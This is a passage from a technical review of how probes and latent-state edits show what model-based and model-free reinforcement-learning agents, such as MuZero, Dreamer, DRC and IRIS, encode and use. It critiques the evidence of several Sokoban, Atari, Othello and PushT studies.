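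But DRC, which is model-free in how researchers built and trained it, still learned some of the game's dynamics. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the weights between its path channels encode how each move changes a position, and that walls produce negative activity which stops a path from running through them. They describe this as part of a learned transition model.

### Position in a foraging agent

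Sokoban shows the whole board at every step, but ForageWorld, the task in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025), requires memory, as do the mazes of Pasukonis and colleagues. The agent lives on a grid of 96 by 96 squares and sees only the 9 by 11 around it. It has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. The view contains no coordinates, so the agent must keep track of its own movements to know its position relative to the start.

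Simmons-Edler and colleagues probed a PPO agent with a 512-unit recurrent layer, trained for 3 billion steps. They fitted ridge regression to the recurrent state, using the first 75% of each episode for training and the rest for testing. The regression predicted the agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance for moments up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. A single regression worked across many arenas. They present this as evidence that agents can develop memory and planning without a world model.

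However, besides the policy and the value, their agent had a third output trained to predict the agent's position, with the true position as the label. This builds the probe into the training, as Pasukonis and colleagues' object-location loss did. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this output, the position could no longer be predicted better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas. They conclude that PPO's loss alone was not enough for the network to encode position.

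The predictions of future positions are also weaker evidence of planning than they may seem. The chance level comes from the average distance the agent moves. If this means the distance moved over the same number of steps, a regression that predicted the agent's current position would do no better than chance. Beating chance requires some information about where the agent is heading, but not necessarily a plan. Agents in ForageWorld often return to their starting point, so a regression could gain a little by shifting the current position towards it. An agent that tends to keep walking in the same direction would also be partly predictable.

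Without the extra output, the result is similar to the near-zero position scores that Nonaka and colleagues got from DreamerV3's recurrent state in Crafter. But those scores may be low only because the memory was reset, so the similarity is weak evidence that a learned dynamics function makes no difference.

### Predicting the next moves of four agents

Only one study in this section examines the internals of both MuZero and model-free agents in the same game. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained four agents on Sokoban for 25 million steps each. Two of them, MuZero and Thinker, plan with a learned model. MuZero uses a fixed search procedure, while Thinker learns how to use its model. The other two, DRC and IMPALA, are model-free, and IMPALA has no recurrent memory.

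For each agent, Chung and colleagues trained a separate network to predict two things from the current board and action. One was the agent's next five actions, with credit only if all five were right. The other was whether the agent would stand on a certain blue square within five steps. The blue square was an ordinary empty square chosen at random and had no effect on the reward. They then gave the predictor something from inside the agent as well:

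| Agent | What the predictor also received |
|---|---|
| MuZero | The sequence of moves that its search visited most, with the predicted boards and rewards |
| Thinker | All the sequences it tried out in its model, with a summary of the search |
| DRC | The recurrent state after each internal update |
| IMPALA | The output of its last convolutional layer |

With 50,000 training examples, the accuracy of predicting MuZero's next five actions rose from 40% to 87%. If errors on the five actions were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. The gain for Thinker was similar. For DRC and IMPALA, the internal state improved predictions of actions only moderately and did not improve predictions for the blue square.

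These results show that an explicit plan predicts behaviour better than a vector of activations does. The predictor received MuZero's planned moves, which unsurprisingly help to predict its next moves. It never received MuZero's latent state, so the results don't show that this state contains more than DRC's. Unlike the original MuZero, the one in this study used a model from Thinker that learned to reproduce the board, with an extra penalty for errors in the raw image.

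Chung and colleagues suggest that DRC and IMPALA may ignore the blue square because, like the colour of the painted corridor, it doesn't affect the reward. But the predictor already received the board, including the blue square, so the agent's internal state could be useful without containing the square, since information about the agent's route would also have helped. In another test with IMPALA, the predictor did slightly better when it received the outputs of all the convolutional blocks instead of only the last block's. Chung and colleagues think the earlier blocks still encode the blue square. If so, training removed it from the last block's output, much as PPO's training may have removed the ball's exact coordinates.

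The same study shows how a researcher could unroll a model-free agent. Chung and colleagues trained a separate world model alongside DRC and IMPALA, and the agents did not use it to choose their actions. They let each agent play five steps inside this model and gave the predictor the resulting sequence. The predictions were better than those for MuZero and Thinker when the predictor had their plans.

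One could run DRC's or IMPALA's encoder on the predicted boards and probe the result, but this would test the added world model more than the agent. When Chung and colleagues deliberately made the world models worse, action predictions generally worsened more for DRC and IMPALA than for the two planners. One of the worse models, which was smaller, predicted boards where the blue square disappeared and boxes moved through walls.

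AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, is an intermediate case. It uses a similar tree search but applies the true rules of the game, so its network encodes a correct board at every point of the search instead of working from an unrolled latent. Bush and colleagues cite a 2022 study of AlphaZero's chess knowledge by McGrath and colleagues among earlier findings that networks represent concepts linearly. AlphaZero and MuZero would be good to compare using probes on Go or chess. Differences on freshly encoded boards would reflect how learning a dynamics function changes the encoder, and MuZero's unrolled latents could be compared with AlphaZero's encodings of the corresponding boards.

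### What a matched comparison needs

To find out whether learning a dynamics function changes what an encoder records, a researcher would have to keep the following equal between the two agents:

- **Observations.** Both agents need the same number of input frames, because a single frame doesn't reveal velocity.
- **Training frames.** Both agents need the same amount of experience, and enough of it to play well, given what Wang and colleagues found with weak agents.
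- **Evaluation data.** The untrained network in Anand and colleagues' study scored 0.51 on Breakout with recordings of random play and 0.34 with recordings of the PPO agent. A difference that large can arise without any change to the network.
- **Latent width.** MuZero's latent state for Atari has 9,216 numbers, and the encoders in Anand and colleagues' study output 256. A linear probe has more to work with in the larger one. If the widths differ, the researcher can reduce both to the same number of dimensions before fitting the probe.
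- **Memory.** A recurrent agent can store a wall it saw 100 steps ago. A feedforward agent can't, with or without a dynamics function.
- **Probe.** The type of probe, the labels, the tuning of the penalty and the score should be the same.

The results for IMPALA suggest that the findings can also depend on which layer the researcher probes. A model-free network has no fixed boundary between an encoder and a dynamics function to guide that choice, so probing several layers would be safest.

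The DRC and ForageWorld studies each examine one kind of agent, and neither includes an agent with an explicit dynamics function for comparison. The ForageWorld study does contain a good comparison of two losses, one with the position output and one without. The table lists the other candidates, including *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), which trained DreamerV3 and PPO for a million steps each on the same foraging task, with the same 64 by 64 pixel images. It compares their scores over 100 episodes, but not their latent states.

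| | MuZero, Thinker, DRC and IMPALA in Sokoban | PPO and an untrained network in Atari | Dreamer and IMPALA in Memory Maze | DreamerV3 and PPO in Animal-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes MuZero or Dreamer | Yes, with a modified MuZero | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same observations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same training frames | Yes | No, one had no training | Yes | Yes |
| Same evaluation data | No, each agent's own play | Yes | No probes | No probes |
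| Same latent width | No | Yes | No probes | No probes |
| Same memory | No | Yes | No probes | No probes |
| Same probe | Only in part | Yes | No probes | No probes |

None of these studies meets the listed conditions for MuZero or Dreamer. The Atari test is the closest in design, but it compares trained agents with untrained ones. The Sokoban study has the right agents but probes them for different things. The Memory Maze probes did not cover the Dreamer and IMPALA agents in the table.

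A matched test could compare MuZero with Schrittwieser and colleagues' Q-learning version of it in Ms. Pacman. The two agents can share an encoder design, input frames and latent width. The Atari interface has 17 labels for the game, including the positions of Ms. Pacman and the ghosts. A researcher could fit identical probes to both encoders on the same recordings, some from random play and some from each agent. If one agent played much better, the researcher could also compare the weaker agent with earlier versions of the stronger one, saved when it scored about as well as the weaker one.

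## Whether a variable that can be read out is used

Suppose an agent's latent state for the painted corridor consists of two numbers, position and colour, and its policy network gives colour a weight of zero. A probe recovers the colour perfectly, but repainting the corridor would never change the agent's actions. The probe's score depends only on the latent state, so it doesn't show whether the policy, value or dynamics function uses the colour.

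By one workable definition, an agent uses a variable if changing only that variable in the latent state changes the agent's outputs as a real change in the game would. Testing this directly requires altering the latent state and observing the outputs. A weaker test compares probe scores with performance across several agents. Probe scores and performance can diverge, as they did for Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's planner, which earned less reward as its dynamics got noisier while its probe scores stayed perfect.

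### Pushing IRIS along a probe's direction

Zhang tried an intervention on IRIS, one of the two Atari world models used earlier to illustrate probe controls. Linear probes had recovered the ball's position better in Pong than in Breakout, with an $R^2$ in Pong of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. Zhang attributes the difference to Pong's simpler screen. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere along 160 pixels, an $R^2$ of 0.97 means a typical error of about 8 pixels. Zhang gives control scores only for Breakout, so a probe on Pong's raw pixels might have done nearly as well.

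For IRIS in Breakout, nonlinear probes beat linear ones by at most 0.06, and Zhang concludes that the code is approximately linear. This conclusion is about what information is present, not whether the model uses it. Probes on the output of IRIS's image encoder already reached an $R^2$ of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the best transformer layer raised it only to 0.85. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, so the ball's position could pass through all ten layers without affecting any prediction.

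To test for use, Zhang altered the hidden states at layer 5:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat w$$

Here $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is the size of the push. Zhang then used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the probabilities for the next image codes had moved. The correlation between $\alpha$ and the divergence was about 0.97 for each of the ball's coordinates and for the paddle. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these representations.

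The correlation can't confirm that, because a larger push in almost any direction changes the predictions more. For small pushes,

$$\text{KL}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\,\hat w^\top F\,\hat w$$

where the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in $h$. Every direction with any effect at all gives a curve of the same shape, proportional to $\alpha^2$. For pushes spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is $\sqrt{15}/4$, or 0.97. A random direction would probably have given the same figure.

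The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect. At $\alpha = 40$, pushing along the paddle's direction produced a divergence of 0.033 and pushing along the ball's directions produced about 0.002, but the correlation was the same. If the unit is nats, a divergence of 0.002 can't shift the probability of any outcome by more than about 3 percentage points on average. When Zhang instead replaced image codes one at a time, replacing the one that covers the score and some of the bricks gave a divergence above 1 and changed about half of the predicted codes.

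Zhang infers from the 16-fold difference that the model relies more on the paddle than on the ball. This is possible, but a push of 40 may change the paddle probe's reading by more pixels than the ball probe's. Zhang also reports no pushes in random directions, so it is unclear whether an arbitrary push of that size would produce more or less than 0.002.

Pushing a latent state along a probe's weights has a further problem, because weights that are good for reading a variable may be wrong for changing it. Suppose the first number in a latent state is the ball's position plus the paddle's, and the second is the paddle's position. The probe for the ball subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. A real movement of the ball would change only the first number. To raise the probe's reading by one pixel, however, the push adds half a pixel to the first number and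 subtracts half a pixel from the second. The new latent state describes a ball one pixel further right and a paddle half a pixel further left, so if the predictions change, the paddle may be the reason.

### Edits with a predicted outcome

An intervention is more convincing when researchers specify the new output in advance. The best-known example comes from Othello, a game on an 8 by 8 board in which a player captures the opponent's discs by enclosing them in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes OthelloGPT, a network built like a language model and trained to continue lists of Othello moves. The network was not given the board or the rules, but probes could recover the board from its activations.

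Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, edited the Othello board that a probe reads from a network's activations. In each of 1,000 positions, they chose a disc to flip and added the probe's direction for its new owner to the activations at the network's layers. If the altered board had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most likely moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. By this count, the network averaged 2.72 errors per position without the edit and 0.10 with it.

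A random edit might disturb the predictions just as much, but it would be unlikely to turn them into the legal moves of a specific different board. The earlier edits in *Emergent World Representations* worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, so the network can't have just recalled a game it had seen. Later work has mostly added evidence that the board state is present in the hidden states. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

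Failed edits are harder to interpret. OthelloGPT changed its predictions only when Nanda and colleagues edited enough of its layers, possibly because later layers could still use the unedited information from earlier ones. Someone who had edited too few layers might have concluded that the network didn't use the board. A successful edit also doesn't show that the network predicts moves only from the board. Late in the game, the legal moves often emerged at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests a shortcut, yet edits still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11 at that stage.

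An equivalent test on IRIS would shift the ball's representation until the probe decodes the ball's position as ten pixels further left. The predicted frames should then show the ball ten pixels further left, with the paddle, bricks and score unchanged. Shifting the representation by the same amount in a random direction should not have this effect.

MuZero outputs no frames, but a researcher can check an edit to its latent state against the real game. They could move the ball ten pixels to the left in the emulator, encode the resulting frames, and check whether the edited state gives the same policy and value as the encoded one. Unrolling the edited state for five steps would test the dynamics function. If that function uses the ball's position, the later rewards and values should also match those of the altered game.

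Two of the Dreamer studies come closer to this standard than the IRIS test does. Bao compared correcting the pendulum's energy with making corrections based on random polynomials, and Sobotka and colleagues edited DreamerV3's memory circuits, aiming for particular changes in behaviour.

### Equal probe scores, unequal planners

A planner whose outputs depend on a variable may still give that variable the wrong weight. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, using LeWM on the block-pushing task PushT. LeWM's planner encodes an image of the goal, unrolls the model for many candidate action sequences, and prefers those whose final latent state is closest to the goal's by Euclidean distance.

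Suppose a planner picks the plan whose final latent state is closest to the goal image's, and the latent state holds the robot hand's position at full scale but the block's position at one tenth of full scale. One plan puts the block exactly in place but leaves the hand 3 units from its position in the goal image, so its latent distance is 3. Another puts the hand in place but leaves the block 10 units away, so its latent distance is only 1. The planner picks the second plan, which fails to put the block in place. A linear probe still recovers the block's position perfectly, because it can multiply by ten. In general, applying any invertible linear map to the latent state leaves the best linear probe's $R^2$ unchanged but can change the order of the distances.

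Wang and colleagues kept the planner and changed the training. They added two small networks, used only during training, with the losses

$$\lVert h_{\text{inv}}(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t\rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert h_{\text{goal}}(z_t, z_g) - a_t\rVert^2$$

The inverse-dynamics loss trains the latents so that a network can infer from them the action taken between one moment and the next. The goal-action loss trains them so that a network can infer the action a demonstrator took on the way to a goal $z_g$. Both losses favour latents that clearly reflect the effects of actions.

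Rank agreement in the table measures whether the planner's distances put plans in the right order. For each of 30 start-goal pairs, Wang and colleagues ran 64 random plans in both the model and the simulator, ranked the plans in each by final distance to the goal, and correlated the two rankings. The last row gives results without a regulariser that keeps the latents from collapsing to nearly the same point.

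| Training on PushT | Success | State, $R^2$ | Action, $R^2$ | Goal action, $R^2$ | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 49.3% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| With the inverse-dynamics loss | 64.0% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| With both losses | 92.7% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| LeWM without its regulariser | 2.0% | −6.14 | 0.14 | −0.67 | 0.03 |

In the first three rows, the probe scores differ by at most 0.03, while success rates span 43 percentage points. The probes detect the collapse in the last row, but their scores can't be used to predict which of the other models would plan well.

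Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to better distances, and the rise in rank agreement from 0.28 to 0.42 supports this for the inverse-dynamics loss. But adding the goal-action loss raised success by another 29 points without raising rank agreement further. Rank agreement was also close to zero for every model among the best 30 plans at the end of the search, where the planner makes its final choice. Much of the improvement must therefore come from something other than the measured ordering.

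The probes may also have missed a relevant difference in content. PushT's state has seven coordinates, and success requires the block's angle to be within 20 degrees of the target. If the score of 0.90 is an average over the coordinates, the $R^2$ could be 0.3 for the angle and 1 for each of the other six. Separate scores for each coordinate would show whether the angle is recovered this poorly.

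The 43-point gap comes from one training run per model, after a single pass through the data. With longer training, the version with both losses reached 98.7%, against 96% for the published LeWM. The difference that the probe scores failed to show was therefore more in how fast the models learned than in their final results.

MuZero, Dreamer and TD-MPC2 score latent states with trained reward and value networks, not by distance from a goal. These networks can learn to multiply the block's position by ten, just as a probe can. This fault should therefore affect these models less, though their networks may still fail to learn the right weights.

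### Probe scores as forecasts of performance

Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether probes can predict how well an agent will learn. (This Zhang is not the one who studied IRIS.) They trained image encoders without rewards on 1.5 million Atari frames, using several architectures and losses. They froze each encoder and trained only a small network on top of it to play, with 100,000 steps of experience. Because the agent can't improve its encoder, its performance should depend heavily on what the encoder makes easy to extract.

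One study compared two sets of probes on the four games it shares with Anand and colleagues' Atari interface: Boxing, Seaquest, Frostbite and Demon Attack. One set predicted variables stored in the console's memory, and the other predicted only whether the current state brings a reward. Across the encoders, the rank correlation between probe results and later performance was 0.527 for the memory labels ($p = 0.058$) and 0.782 for the reward labels ($p < 0.05$).

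Reward probes would plausibly forecast better because the memory labels include clocks, displays and objects that rarely affect the outcome, and the average includes them all. A reward label depends on whichever combination of variables earns points.

But the comparison covers only about ten encoders, so a rough 95% interval around 0.527 runs from −0.15 to 0.87, which includes 0.782. The memory labels may therefore predict performance about as well as the reward labels, or not at all. The result for reward probes is firmer, because Zhang and colleagues also found a significant correlation on all nine of their games.

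Even when the rank correlation is good, predictions for individual agents can be far off. Two encoders had reward F1 scores of 67.4% and 67.7%, yet the agents built on them averaged 0.50 and 0.83 on the scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human play. Much of the difference came from Demon Attack, where one agent scored about 1,050 points and the other about 4,370.

Zhang and colleagues also applied reward probes to latents that the models predicted without new images. For one of the better models, F1 fell from 67.5% on encoded latents to 39.5% after five predicted steps and 30.2% after ten. This loss couldn't hurt the agents' play, because the agents used the encoder and not the transition model. A similar loss could matter a great deal in MuZero, because its search evaluates predicted latents.

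### A DreamerV3 agent that lost a skill

In the PushT study, models with similar information differed in success. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026) reports a comparable gap within a single agent over time. Nijjer trained DreamerV3 on four small gridworld tasks in sequence and kept all earlier experience in the world model's training data. In each of three runs, the agent got worse at SimpleCrossing, where it must find the gap in a wall. Its average return on that task ended at 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, while its returns on the other three tasks stayed at about 0.8 or higher.

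To test what the world model had retained, Nijjer subtracted the average predicted reward at steps without reward from the average at steps where the agent had actually succeeded. For SimpleCrossing, the final difference was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times its size right after the agent learned the task. The model also still correctly predicted when an episode should end.

Most of these tests use the outputs of the agent's own reward, value and termination networks, which kept learning throughout. They show that the latent state still supported good reward predictions, but not that it held any particular variable, such as the location of the gap. The value network's average estimate on old tasks rose from 0.84 to 0.91, which Nijjer counts as retained knowledge. This evidence is weaker because Dreamer's value network is supposed to estimate the reward the current actor will get, so high values for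 a task that the actor now often fails may be overestimates.

A recovery experiment provides better evidence. Nijjer froze the world model and retrained only the actor on imagined sequences that began from stored SimpleCrossing observations. In one version, the actor copied the quarter of those sequences that the frozen reward and value networks scored highest. Its return in the real environment rose from 0.38 to 0.85 in one run and from 0.66 to 0.92 and 0.85 in the others, without any new play. The frozen model therefore contained enough information to do the task well, and the actor had failed to fully use it.

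With Dreamer's usual reinforcement learning on the same frozen model, none of the three runs recovered reliably. One reached 0.84 and fell back to 0.38, another dropped to zero, and the third never exceeded 0.57. Whether an agent can act on information thus depends on the learning method as well as the latent state. Two of the actors started the recovery test at 0.66, so in those runs the skill had weakened but not disappeared. Nijjer tested only small gridworlds and one task order. The result also depends on stored experience, because without it the world model lost its information about an old task too.

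The latent states also changed during training. A fixed readout of the actions for an old task got worse, while the networks that kept training adapted to the change. Transferred and refitted probes differ in the same way after unrolling. A researcher who fitted a probe early in training and reused it later could mistake a change in encoding for forgetting.

### Inferences from high and low scores

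A high probe score that holds up against the controls suggests that the reward and value networks could use the variable, but not that they do. Editing the hidden state and checking for a predicted outcome can provide evidence that they do. Nijjer's recovery test can at least show that the information is enough for good behaviour.

If the latent state holds no information about the ball, networks that receive only the latent state can't use any. But a low probe score rarely proves that the information is absent, and the Othello studies show that a poor choice of labels can easily mislead. When the labels were black, white and empty, a linear probe on OthelloGPT was only about 75% accurate, against 62% for always guessing the most common state of each square. Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe's accuracy rose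 to 99.5%. The network had encoded each disc relative to the player whose turn it was. A linear probe can't convert that encoding into black or white, because it would have to reverse its answer on every other move.

An average score can also be low because the agent needs the variable only some of the time. Suppose a Breakout agent encodes the ball's horizontal position exactly when the ball is in the lowest fifth of the screen, and outputs a constant otherwise. If the ball spends a fifth of its time there and its horizontal position varies equally at all heights, a linear probe gets an $R^2$ of 0.2. The agent could still catch every ball if it has enough time to move the paddle once the ball enters that region. Scoring the probe separately on frames in which the ball is about to reach the paddle would show that the agent encodes the position when it needs it.
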